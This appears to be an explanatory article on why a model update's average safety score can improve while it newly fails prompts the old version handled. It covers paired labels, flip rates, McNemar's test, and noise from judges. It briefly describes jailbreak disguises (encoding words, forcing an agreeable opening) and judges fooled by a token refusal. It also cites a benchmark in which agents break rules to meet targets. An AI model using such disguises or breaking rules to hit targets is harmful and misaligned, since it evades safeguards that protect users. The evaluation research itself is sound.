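# Why aggregate safety scores can improve while a model update reintroduces failures on previously handled prompts

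## How a model update is tested for safety

Developers often replace their large language models, which are programs that write text in reply to a prompt. Anthropic, an American developer, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and version 5.1 in September, then announced the next version in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Developers run safety tests before such a release, and most readers take away an average from them, the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer. This average can improve even though the new version gives unsafe answers to some prompts that the old version handled. In *SURE*, a proposed procedure for reviewing updates, Han, Jung and Lee consider such failures especially serious where public institutions depend on a model.

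### What an update changes

A model update does not have to change the weights. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes that providers make after release into three layers. At the model layer, the provider changes the weights, for instance by post-training, which teaches a model that already predicts text how to answer people and what to decline, or by quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision. At the system layer, the provider leaves the weights alone and changes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first words), the classifiers that screen questions and answers, or the rules that route a question to one model or another. The surface layer covers differences between a provider's chatbot and its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model.

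Claude Fable 5 shows how the system layer can affect the answers users get. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 has safeguards that pass questions on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. These safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests, and Mythos 5 lacks some of them. If Anthropic changed the threshold for triggering them, some users would get different answers even though the models' weights hadn't changed.

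A model can also change while its name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall traced the API name deepseek-chat, which belongs to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Such a name is an alias, which the provider points to whichever version it chooses, whereas a snapshot is one fixed version. Software that calls an alias receives each update without any action by the customer. A safety score therefore applies to a particular model in a particular setup, and outsiders often cannot tell which. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a review of public documentation from 13 providers, found none whose documents fully link a published evaluation to the system in service.

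### From prompts to a score

The tester starts with a list of prompts, called a suite. Some prompts ask plainly for something harmful, such as help with a phishing website. Others are adversarial, meaning that the tester disguises the same request to try to get past the model's training, for example by encoding the words or adding an instruction to begin the answer with agreement. In the simplest design, the model answers each prompt once. A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, then labels each answer safe or unsafe. These labels only approximate what the developer means by unsafe. The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of unsafe labels divided by the number of prompts, so a lower rate is safer.

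Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) warn in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two failure rates with the same name can measure different things. Some testers run each prompt once, while others run it many times and count it as failed if any answer is unsafe. In an experiment on Meta's Llama 2, Huang and colleagues took 392 answers per prompt. With that many answers, a prompt that draws an unsafe answer one time in a hundred has about a 98% chance of failing, compared with 1% in a single-try test. The prompts can also be unsuitable for the test. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten prompts on political activities in a suite by Chu and colleagues, and judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

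Developers often report the share of responses that are harmless instead of the attack success rate (ASR). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which describes the company's tests of that model, gives a "harmless response rate" over prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the API, with no system prompt, the rate was 94.67%, which corresponds to an ASR of about 5.3%. On the company's chatbot site, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, it was 99.53%.

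A refusal is an answer in which the model declines the request, and counting refusals can overstate or understate how many answers are unsafe. The first version of *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a study of Google's Gemma models, reported a 100% success rate for attacks about copyright in every generation because it counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success, although the judge did not label most of those answers harmful. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 declining to name an injection dose but then explaining in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades conservatively, and it flagged many answers like this for their procedural detail even when they discouraged drug use.

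A model that declined everything would have a perfect ASR but be useless. Testers therefore run a second set of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects and count how many the model declines, which are called over-refusals. Fable 5.1 over-refused 0% of these prompts through the API and 0.34% on the chatbot site, so the system prompt that made the model safer also made it slightly more likely to refuse harmless prompts. The same trade-off can occur between versions. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also over-refused more.

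To compare two versions of a model, the tester has to give both the same prompts. A fixed set of prompts kept for this purpose is called a frozen safety suite. A fair comparison also keeps the judge, the settings and the number of tries the same. Tests can change between releases, however. Anthropic notes in the Fable 5.1 card that its results for older models differ from those in earlier cards because of "routine evaluation updates", and for this release it replaced its test of influence operations with a broader one. Comparing a figure from an earlier card with one from the September card would therefore mix changes in the model with changes in the test. A frozen suite also has a limitation, because old prompts cannot reveal new weaknesses. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely in service, recommends testing each update with both a persistent set, to catch changes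 on known requests, and a fresh one.

### Ten prompts

Suppose the old and new versions of a model each answer the same ten prompts once, and a judge grades the answers without error. The old version fails three prompts and the new version fails two.

| Prompt | Old version | New version | Result of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | safe | no change |
| 2 | safe | safe | no change |
| 3 | unsafe | safe | newly safe |
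| 4 | safe | safe | no change |
| 5 | unsafe | safe | newly safe |
| 6 | safe | safe | no change |
| 7 | safe | safe | no change |
| 8 | unsafe | unsafe | persistent failure |
| 9 | safe | unsafe | newly unsafe |
| 10 | safe | safe | no change |

The ASR falls from 30% to 20%, an improvement overall, but the result for prompt 9 has got worse. If prompt 9 asks for a phishing email, supposedly for staff training, the old version declined and the new version writes it. If the new version had instead failed on prompts 5 and 8, the ASR would still be 20%, but no prompt would have got worse. A reader needs the table to tell these two updates apart, because their percentages are the same.

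In a real test suite, one changed label is weaker evidence than in this example. Judges make mistakes, and a model may answer the same prompt differently on a second try, so the label for prompt 9 might have changed even without an update.

Writers on the subject often call a failure like the one on prompt 9 "reintroduced". Strictly, the word implies that an earlier version failed on the prompt, the developer fixed the fault, and the newest version has it again. Two columns of labels show only that the old version handled the prompt and the new one does not, which is all that "newly unsafe" means. Showing that the failure was reintroduced would require a third column for the earlier version.

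### Failures of other kinds

Prompt 8 is a persistent failure, meaning that the model failed on it both before and after the update. Anthropic reports a real pattern of this kind, in which the model refuses an explicit request and then supplies closely related detail. The company says it had seen this pattern in past releases, which is evidence about a type of answer rather than any single prompt. Some of the prompts involved were probably newly unsafe, because Fable 5.1 scored lower than its predecessors and most of its gap to Claude Opus 5 came from prompts about illegal substances, where this pattern appeared.

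Testers can also wrongly blame an update for a weakness that the old version already had. Training against known attacks often leaves a model open to others. In *The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening*, models trained against only one of three automated attack methods (PAIR, Crescendo or AutoDAN) still had double-digit attack success rates against methods outside their training. If a tester first tries a method in the week after a release and it works, the timing suggests a regression. Testers can check by running the same attack on the old version, if it is still available. If the attack works there too, the weakness predates the update. If the old version resists it, the prompt is newly unsafe, even though no test suite included it when the update shipped.

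Other updates are worse on average. Attack success rose 14.7 percentage points from the second Gemma generation to the third, then fell 21.3 points from the third to the fourth. Both changes held in each of three repeat runs, though three runs are too few for statistical significance. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) likewise concludes that robustness can rise or fall between versions, and that the changes are uneven across categories of harm. When the average worsens, reviewers at least know to look for the prompts responsible.

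Whether an update scores worse on average depends on the setup. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the harmless response rate fell from 96.94% to 94.67% through the API but barely changed on the chatbot site, from 99.54% to 99.53%. These scores cover whole test suites, so they do not show which prompts had different results.

### Who relied on the old answer

Someone who first adopts the model after the update benefits from a failure rate of 20% rather than 30%, and has little reason to care that the old version answered prompt 9 safely. The new failure on that prompt matters to people who already relied on the old answer.

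Operators, the companies that build products on another company's model, are the clearest example. An operator tests its product on one version of the model, finds that the prompts its customers are likely to send get safe answers, and launches. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, point out that vendors retire old models on published schedules, so customers must migrate or lose access. The safety of the move, they note, depends on what software engineers call backward compatibility, which means that the new version still does, case by case, what the old one did. Their measurements cover knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, not harmful requests, but an operator that must pass a safety test is in the same position. If a bank's assistant receives prompt 9 every week and never receives prompts 3 or 5, the update has made that product less safe, regardless of how the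 ASR changed.

The repair may not reach the operator either. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 it found some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and it largely dealt with them by changing the system prompt of its chatbot site, with work on the model's training left for later releases. A company that calls the model through the API writes its own system prompt, and gets the benefit only if it adds similar instructions. (The finding is about a category of conversation; it does not show which prompts changed.)

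Users have less information than operators do. A parent may let a teenager use a chatbot because it refused a certain kind of question, and will probably not check again after every release. The parent may not even know that there was a release, because none of the seven providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot is using.

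Reviewers inside and outside the developer keep a log of prompts that draw unsafe answers. When a reviewer reports such a prompt, the developer retrains the model, and the reviewer marks the entry "fixed" after confirming that the next version answers safely. If a later version fails on that prompt, the entry is wrong, but a lower attack success rate (ASR) gives nobody a reason to reopen it. The reviewer will find out only by running the old prompt again.

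## What an average can and cannot say about individual prompts

A reviewer can read a ten-prompt table row by row, but real suites are much longer, so the reviewer has to count the rows of each kind. Suppose a suite has 1,000 prompts, and the old version gives unsafe answers to 120 of them and the new version to 80. The attack success rate (ASR) falls from 12% to 8%. Given only these totals, the number of prompts that went from safe to unsafe answers could be anywhere from 0 to 80.

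### The two-by-two table

Each prompt has one label from the old version and one from the new, which puts it in one of four cells. The totals of 120 and 80 fit many different tables, including this one:

| | New version safe | New version unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version safe** | a = 855 | b = 25 | 880 |
| **Old version unsafe** | c = 65 | d = 55 | 120 |
| **Total** | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

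The updated model fails the 25 prompts in cell b, which the old version handled, and handles the 65 in cell c, which the old version failed. Both versions handle the 855 prompts in cell a and fail the 55 in cell d.

With N for the number of prompts, the old ASR is (c + d)/N and the new ASR is (b + d)/N. Subtracting the old rate from the new one removes d, because persistent failures count equally in both:

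change in ASR = (b − c)/N

In the example this is (25 − 65)/1,000, a fall of 4 percentage points. An update that broke no prompts and fixed 40 would produce the same fall, and so would one that broke 80 and fixed 120. The ASR improves whenever c is larger than b, however large b is.

*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a model whose accuracy rises by one point because it corrects 6% of cases and introduces errors on another 5%. In measured updates, gains can outnumber losses by much more. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) studied retrievers, which find passages for a language model to read. One replacement found a relevant passage for 2,959 of 3,452 questions, up from 1,600 with the old retriever. It succeeded on 1,422 questions where the old one had failed and failed on 63 where the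 old one had succeeded, for a net gain of 1,359.

Labels can also change when the average stays the same. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers their training started from. Both were right on 78.3% of test images, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If the changes split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of images without improving accuracy.

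### What the two totals allow

Developers usually publish only the totals. A reader who knows that the old version failed 120 prompts and the new version failed 80 can still find a range for b. Every newly unsafe prompt is among the new version's 80 failures, so b is at most 80. It may be zero, because the old version could have failed all 80 of those prompts too.

In general, b has one more lower limit and one more upper limit. If the ASR rises, b must be at least as large as the increase in failures, because only newly failing prompts can raise the count. And b can't exceed the number of prompts that the old version handled safely, here 880. With F for the number of failures, b is at least the larger of 0 and F(new) − F(old), and at most the smaller of F(new) and N − F(old).

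Because of the upper limit, a very low failure rate means that few individual prompts can be newly unsafe. If Claude Fable 5.1's harmless response rate of 99.53% on the chatbot site is a plain average with one answer per prompt, at most 0.47% of the prompts can be newly unsafe. Its API rate is 2.27 points below Fable 5's, and between 2.27% and 5.33% of the prompts there would be newly unsafe, assuming both versions answered the same ones.

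One reference point within this range is the number of newly unsafe prompts to expect if the two versions failed independently, meaning that a failure by one didn't change the chance of a failure by the other. The old version handles 88% of the 1,000 prompts and the new version fails 8%, so the expected number is 0.88 × 0.08 × 1,000, or about 70. Yan and colleagues call this a naive estimate and divide the observed number of newly unsafe prompts by it to get a relative rate. For b = 25, the relative rate is 25/70.4, or about 36%.

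Failures in real versions are unlikely to be independent, because prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for its successor. When Yan and colleagues replaced a small image classifier with a larger one of similar design, 4.9% of images became newly wrong, about 27% of the estimate under independence. The same reduction can't be assumed to hold for safety tests, because a developer may train the new version on exactly the prompts that the old version failed. This would shrink d and leave mostly new failures, which could push b above 70 and close to 80.

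### Rates of newly unsafe prompts

A reviewer who has the paired labels can count b directly. Yan and colleagues define the negative flip rate as the share of all test items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In the example, it is b/N = 25/1,000, or 2.5%. This rate can change even when the error rate barely does. Yan and colleagues cut it from 6.4% to about 2.4% by changing how they trained the new model, while the error rate stayed near 30%.

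The 95% confidence interval for the 2.5% runs from about 1.7% to 3.7%, using the Wilson method, as Irankhah and Arif do for their rates. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, notes that a test of this kind treats the prompts as a random sample from a larger population, and that without this assumption the difference on these items is a fixed number. The result for the 1,000 prompts in a frozen suite therefore has no sampling error, although some of the 25 labels may have changed at random. A reviewer who wants to generalize to similar prompts outside the suite needs the interval, and has to ask whether the suite resembles a random sample of them.

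Test suites often contain many variants of the same request, so their prompts are not independent. If ten of the 25 newly unsafe prompts are rewordings of one phishing request, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, and a confidence interval that treats them as independent is too narrow. Kotawala compared nine pairs of neighbouring models on a leaderboard for a knowledge test and found that in four pairs the gap was too small for the test to resolve reliably. After allowing for the grouping of questions into 14 subjects, the number rose to six.

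Cai and colleagues instead divide the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate. The result, which they call negative flip impact, is the share of the new model's errors that the old model didn't make. In the example it is 25/80, or 31%. They measured values of up to 29% when updating programs that turn a user's spoken or typed request into a structured command. The 29% came from an update to a larger model that improved accuracy by less than one point.

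An update can have a high negative flip impact and still make the model safer overall. If the new version in the example had also fixed 50 of the 55 persistent failures, it would have only 30 failures left, 25 of them newly unsafe. The impact would rise from 31% to 83%, even though the model would be safer and b would be unchanged. The value of b is therefore more useful to someone who relied on the old version, while the impact is more useful to a developer working out where the remaining failures come from.

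Irankhah and Arif also use the name "negative-flip rate", but they divide the number of negative flips by the old system's successes. Their definition gives 25/880, or 2.8%, for the example. The two definitions differ more when the old system succeeded less often. The 63 questions lost in the retriever update are 3.9% of the old retriever's successes but 1.8% of all questions. Published flip rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

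All of these figures concern images, search or parsing. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) provides paired labels from a safety test, though it compares models from different developers, not successive versions of one model. The models received 1,377 ordinary programming requests, and a model failed a request if its code contained the address of a scam website. GPT-5 failed 303 requests and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 178, so an operator moving from GPT-5 to Gemini would see the failure rate drop from 22.0% to 12.9%. But Gemini failed 91 requests that GPT-5 had handled. That gives a negative flip rate of 6.6% and a negative flip impact of 51%, which means that just over half of the failures after the switch would be new to the operator's product.

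### McNemar's test

A fall from 120 failures to 80 could be luck in the choice of prompts. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, is the standard way to check this for paired yes-or-no results. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) describes several versions. The exact version works as follows for the example.

1. Set aside the 855 prompts that both versions handled and the 55 that both failed. They contribute nothing to the difference. This leaves 25 + 65 = 90 discordant prompts.
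2. Assume that the update made no difference on average. A discordant prompt is then equally likely to be newly unsafe or newly safe, like the two sides of a fair coin, and the expected split is 45 to 45.
3. Calculate the probability that 90 tosses of a fair coin give 25 heads or fewer. The probability of exactly k heads is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of 90, divided by 2 to the power of 90. Adding these up from k = 0 to k = 25 gives about 0.000015.
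4. Double the result, because an equally lopsided split in the other direction would have been just as surprising. The p-value is about 0.00003.

An appendix to *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a small hypothetical example in which two methods disagree on nine problems, with eight fixes and one break. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, the nine results would be like coin tosses. Nine tosses have 512 possible sequences, and ten of them contain at most one head. Doubling 10/512 for a two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.039. With five or fewer disagreements, the test can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold for significance even if they all go the same way, however large the suite is.

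The exact version is also conservative. Fagerland and colleagues calculated that, at the 5% threshold, it would wrongly report a difference barely more than 3% of the time, even with 100 pairs. They recommend a variant called mid-p, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed from the two-sided p-value. In the example, this changes the p-value from 0.00003 to 0.00002, which makes no practical difference. In a medical study they reanalysed, with 16 changes one way and 6 the other, the exact p-value was 0.053 and the mid-p value was 0.035, so the result was significant only with mid-p.

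McNemar's test checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain, and a p-value of 0.00003 is strong evidence that they do. The reviewer can conclude that the new version fails less often on prompts like these. The result doesn't show that 25 newly unsafe prompts is an acceptable number, because the improvement could be significant even with a much larger b. In the worst case the totals allow, all 80 of the new version's failures are new, so b is 80 and c is 120. The p-value is then about 0.006, which is still significant in favor of the new version.

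A result that isn't significant can be just as misleading. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash, which failed 612 requests, and Qwen3-Coder, which failed 628. Their test statistic implies that the two models disagreed on 166 requests, with Gemini alone failing 75 and Qwen alone failing 91. An operator who switched from Qwen to Gemini on the strength of that result would see failures on 75 requests that Qwen had handled safely. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of fairness audits for medical AI, makes the general point that a test of direction can miss opposing effects that cancel out, while a plain count of flips omits their direction. A reviewer therefore needs to see b and c, the counts of requests that only one model failed, separately.

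### Putting a limit on new failures

A developer who wants to keep b small has to set a limit on b itself, for example by requiring an upper confidence bound on b/N to stay below a chosen figure. With 25 newly unsafe prompts among 1,000, the 95% upper bound on the rate in the wider population is about 3.5%. The new version would therefore fail a 3% limit, even though the observed rate is 2.5% and McNemar's test gave a very low p-value. With the same observed rate on a larger suite, the bound would be tighter and the new version might pass.

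A limit on the failure rate still allows some failures, and they can fall on any prompts. Failure is unacceptable on a few prompts, such as requests for help with a weapon or a request that a particular customer's users send every day. The developer can list these prompts and refuse to ship any version that fails one of them. This protects the listed prompts, but it doesn't estimate the failure rate across a population of prompts or give any assurance about prompts left off the list.

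Even when b is zero, the best possible result on a suite, some uncertainty remains. If the true share of newly unsafe prompts is p, the chance that n independently chosen prompts include none of them is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise drug trials, recommends this rule for samples larger than 30 and warns that observing no harmful events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless. If none of 1,000 prompts is newly unsafe, the reviewer can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts with no new failures.

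The count n must include only independent prompts. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that carry out tasks with software tools would break rules to meet a performance target. Each of its 40 scenarios had two wordings, making 80 runs per model. Claude Opus 4.7 failed none of them, so no run can have become newly unsafe in the update from Opus 4.5. Dividing 3 by 80 would put the failure rate below 3.8%. But two wordings of one scenario are not independent, so the paper counted 40 scenarios and, with a slightly stricter interval, reported an upper bound of 8.81%. This bound also applies to newly unsafe scenarios, which are a subset of all failures.

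### Which prompts count for more

An ordinary ASR weights every prompt equally, so the result depends on which prompts the suite's builders chose to include. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, 19 of the 40 scenarios are about healthcare, so healthcare accounts for nearly half of each model's score, a weighting that would suit a hospital better than a bank.

A reviewer can instead weight prompts by how much harm an unsafe answer would do, or by how often real users send them. The weighted failure rate then changes by the total weight of the newly unsafe prompts minus that of the newly safe ones, divided by the weight of the whole suite. In the example, 65 prompts became safe and 25 became unsafe, so the update raises the weighted failure rate if the newly unsafe prompts weigh on average more than 65/25 = 2.6 times as much as the newly safe ones.

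The table shows how this could happen. In the second row, the newly unsafe prompts are requests for help with serious violence, and each counts five times as much as any other prompt. In the third row, the newly safe prompts are elaborately disguised requests that few people make. They account for 0.5% of real requests, compared with 2% for the newly unsafe prompts and 1% for the persistent failures.

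| Weighting | Old version's failure rate | New version's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| By severity | 10.9% | 16.4% |
| By frequency of use | 1.5% | 3.0% |

The weights are invented, and some other weights would make the update look better than the plain ASR does. A reader who sees only one of the three rows can't work out the other two.

Li and colleagues measured severity in real models, but they scored the model's conduct in each run rather than weighting the scenarios in advance. Judges scored each run from 0 to 5, with 3 or more counting as a failure. Between two versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2, the failure rate rose from 32.5% to 33.8% while mean severity fell from 1.47 to 1.34. The change in failure rate was within sampling noise, so this is a weak example of an update that makes one measure worse and the other better. The evidence is better for GLM,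 another Chinese model. Its mean severity fell from 1.96 to 0.92, which is too large a drop to attribute to the choice of scenarios, but the fall in its failure rate from 30.4% to 25.0% could be due to that choice.

A severity score can show changes that the two-by-two table doesn't. If an answer's score goes from 5 to 3, the prompt stays in cell d, and if it goes from 0 to 2, the prompt stays in cell a. Llama 4 Maverick failed less often than GPT-5.5 in the same tests, 16.2% against 21.2%, but had a higher mean severity, 1.68 against 0.71. Even if all of Llama's failures had received the maximum score, they would have contributed only 0.81 to its mean, so the rest came from runs that counted as passes.

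The threshold for success also affects which update appears to break the most. Irankhah and Arif first counted a search as successful if it returned any relevant passage. By that standard, SPLADE, one of three replacement retrievers, lost the smallest share of the old system's successes on one set of questions, at 1.9%. When they required every relevant passage, it lost the largest share, at 17.3%. A safety reviewer makes a similar choice when deciding whether to count a refusal that includes some useful detail as unsafe.

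Weights for frequency are harder to obtain, because a test suite doesn't show how often people send its prompts. Chen and colleagues built their set of 1,377 requests from ones that had led all four earlier models to produce scam addresses, so those models had a failure rate of 100% on it by construction. Over the full pool of more than 265,000 requests, about 4.2% of the programs the models wrote contained such an address. Even that pool started from known scam sites, and the researchers caution that their benchmark measures performance under stress and does not estimate how often ordinary programmers would receive malicious code. A provider could estimate frequencies from its own usage records, and an operator from the requests its product receives, but the two estimates would differ.

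### Breaking the average down by category

Many safety reports break down the ASR by category of harm, which can reveal a decline in safety that the overall figure hides. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* found that Opus 4.8 was weakest on operational and technical requests, Fable 5 on informational ones, and Fable 5.1 on a group that the researchers call persuadable. An operator whose users mostly ask for information could conclude that Fable 5 deserves extra testing, whatever its overall score. These category-level results do not show which prompts changed.

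Suppose the 1,000 prompts in the example fall into three categories:

| Category | Prompts | Old failures | New failures | Newly unsafe (b) | Newly safe (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 400 | 57 | 15 | 3 | 45 |
| Self-harm | 300 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Weapons | 300 | 33 | 35 | 12 | 10 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **120** | **80** | **25** | **65** |

A published breakdown would normally include only the first four columns. It would show that the whole improvement came from fraud and that weapons got slightly worse, which the overall fall from 12% to 8% does not show. But it would narrow the possible range of b only from 0–80 to 2–80, because the two extra failures on weapons mean that at least two prompts are newly unsafe.

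The self-harm row would show 30 failures both before and after the update, even though ten of its prompts became unsafe, because ten others became safe. The formula for the whole suite also applies within each category, so the change in a category's failure rate reflects only the difference between b and c.

Smaller categories reduce this problem, but prompts that look alike can still get very different results. Li and colleagues had models check experimental data against statistical thresholds and write a report. The models broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission and in 4.5% when it was for a research grant renewal. A reviewer who put both tasks in a category called "research integrity" would get an average that matched neither rate. Dividing the categories further eventually leaves one prompt in each, which makes the breakdown a prompt-by-prompt comparison.

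## When a changed label is not a changed model

Some labels will often differ between two runs of an unchanged model, because its answers vary and judges make mistakes. A single label therefore may not show how the model usually responds to a prompt, yet comparing versions prompt by prompt relies on it doing so. A tester who mistook the second run for a new version would see these false flips as newly unsafe and newly safe prompts.

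### Chance in the answers

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. A prompt therefore has some probability of drawing an unsafe answer, and a single run shows only one draw. Suppose this probability is 5% for every one of 1,000 prompts, and a developer runs the model twice. A prompt will look newly unsafe if its first answer is safe and its second is not:

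1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 47.5

About 48 prompts would appear newly unsafe, and about as many newly safe, even though the model had not changed. The ASR would be close to 5% both times.

When an unchanged model is tested twice, some prompts that drew a safe answer the first time can draw an unsafe one the second time by chance. The expected number of these false flips is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the prompts, where p is each prompt's probability of an unsafe answer. With 1,000 prompts and an attack success rate (ASR) of 5%, the expected number is highest, at 47.5, when every prompt has a 5% chance of an unsafe answer. It falls to 25 if 100 prompts fail half the time and the rest never do, and to zero if 50 prompts always fail and the rest never do. The ASR gives only the average of p, so a tester can't work out the expected number of false flips from it.

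In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much labels vary on 876 harmful requests. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each request 20 times across four temperatures, and a judge labeled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. Two runs would differ on fewer requests, because one differing answer in 20 was enough for a request to count here. Some of the changes were only between refusals and partial answers. When Larsen used just two labels, the average share of requests with mixed labels fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial answers counted as unsafe, and to 11.4% if they counted as safe.

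Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick the most probable next word, which in theory gives the same answer every time. In Larsen's test, 5% to 12% of requests still received more than one label across five runs at this setting. Part of the reason is that computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order of addition, and that order can depend on how many requests the server is processing together. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

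### Chance in the grading

Suppose now that both versions handle 900 prompts safely, and that the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers. A prompt will look newly unsafe if the judge grades the old answer correctly and the new one wrongly:

900 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 17.6

About 18 prompts therefore appear newly unsafe, and again about as many appear newly safe. In the earlier 1,000-prompt example, both versions handled 855 prompts, so judge errors at this rate could account for about 17 of the 25 newly unsafe prompts.

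The calculation assumes that the judge's two gradings are independent. If both versions give the same refusal word for word, and the judge always gives the same text the same label, it will repeat any mistake and no label will change. Larsen could check the judge's consistency because some answers at temperature zero were identical. The judge gave mixed labels to identical answers for 1 of 643 requests with Llama 3.1, but for 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. A low error rate on one model's answers therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on another's.

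Inconsistent judges complicate the evidence on jailbreaks (adversarial prompts). Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) describe jailbreaks that succeed in only five of ten attempts, although the method behind them has a published success rate of 80%. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, the attack success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. It did not fall when the judge's temperature was set to zero, so the drop came from the judge, not the model being attacked. Their test set had only ten prompts, so the exact sizes of these effects are unreliable.

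### Errors that repeat

Some grading errors depend on the style of an answer, and they recur even if the judge grades the answer many times. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed sentences before or after 600 saved answers, without changing the answers themselves, and gave them to eight judges. Putting a token refusal ("I can't help with that") in front of a harmful answer changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" labels to "safe", but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Llama Guard 4, a classifier built for moderation, changed 12.3% of its correct labels when the answer began by mentioning a university course. Another moderation classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, changed at most 1.2% for any addition.

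Taking the majority of three gradings only reduced GPT-4o-mini's share of changed labels from 19.9% to 18.2%. Instructing the same model to ignore tone and grade only usable harmful content cut it to 1.7%. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of safety judges, found that changes such as the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful answers that a judge labels safe (the false negative rate) by up to 0.24 on the same dataset.

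This matters for updates because a new version often has a different style. Both versions failed the same 55 of the suite's 1,000 prompts. If only the new version began these answers with a token refusal, a judge with GPT-4o-mini's weakness would label about 11 of them newly safe, although they still contained the harmful content. If only the old version began them this way, about 11 would look newly unsafe, although the old answers were just as harmful.

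*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels and found them little better than chance. It tested them only on answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most plain refusals. Those are easy to grade, so a judge's accuracy over a whole suite should be much higher. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the answers, which matters more for comparing versions. On answers to undisguised requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model.

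These were unrelated models, and two versions of one model may differ less, but even a small difference in error rates would matter. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of the old version's safe answers and 4% of the new version's, then among 900 prompts that both handle safely, about 35 will look newly unsafe and 17 newly safe, so the update would appear to have made the model worse. Adding more judges may not correct this, because judges in the same study sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

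### Measuring the noise floor

The simplest way to measure the noise floor is to run the old version a second time, with the same prompts, settings and judge, and count the labels that change. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) did this in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, using Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 questions that test knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. An identical rerun changed whether the answer counted as correct on 1.31% of the questions. Switching to other hardware or serving software, which in theory should have no effect, changed it on 2.4% to 2.8%.

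Kübler and colleagues then tested compressed versions of the model. FP8, which stores and processes numbers with eight bits, changed the result on 8.71% of questions, but its accuracy was 0.04 points higher than the original's. KV-FP8, which uses eight-bit numbers for the model's working memory of the text so far, changed the result on 9.03% of questions and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points. They used a one-sided version of McNemar's test to check whether losses outnumbered gains by more than chance would explain. It gave strong evidence of a decline for KV-FP8 (p = 0.00002) and none for FP8. They argue that the number of flips alone is a poor sign of degradation, because flips also occur when nothing has got worse.

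Their argument is sound for average accuracy, but someone who relied on particular answers cares whether those answers changed. By their percentages, FP8 turned roughly 1,100 correct answers into wrong ones, compared with about 160 in the plain rerun. The higher count doesn't prove that the model became less reliable on those questions. If it gets a question right about half the time, any small disturbance can change its answer without changing its chance of being right.

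One way to separate these cases is to look for flips on questions where the result had been stable. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times on one large set, with a little randomness, and removed the questions whose result never varied. Of the 1,864 results that KV-FP8 had changed on the full set, 1,662 remained. The other 202 were on questions that the original had got right or wrong in all ten runs, so they are more likely to be real changes. Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving such questions out because they rarely flip and so lengthen the test. This suits a test of the average, but a safety reviewer has reason to keep them, since users have learned to trust the model on prompts that the old version always handled.

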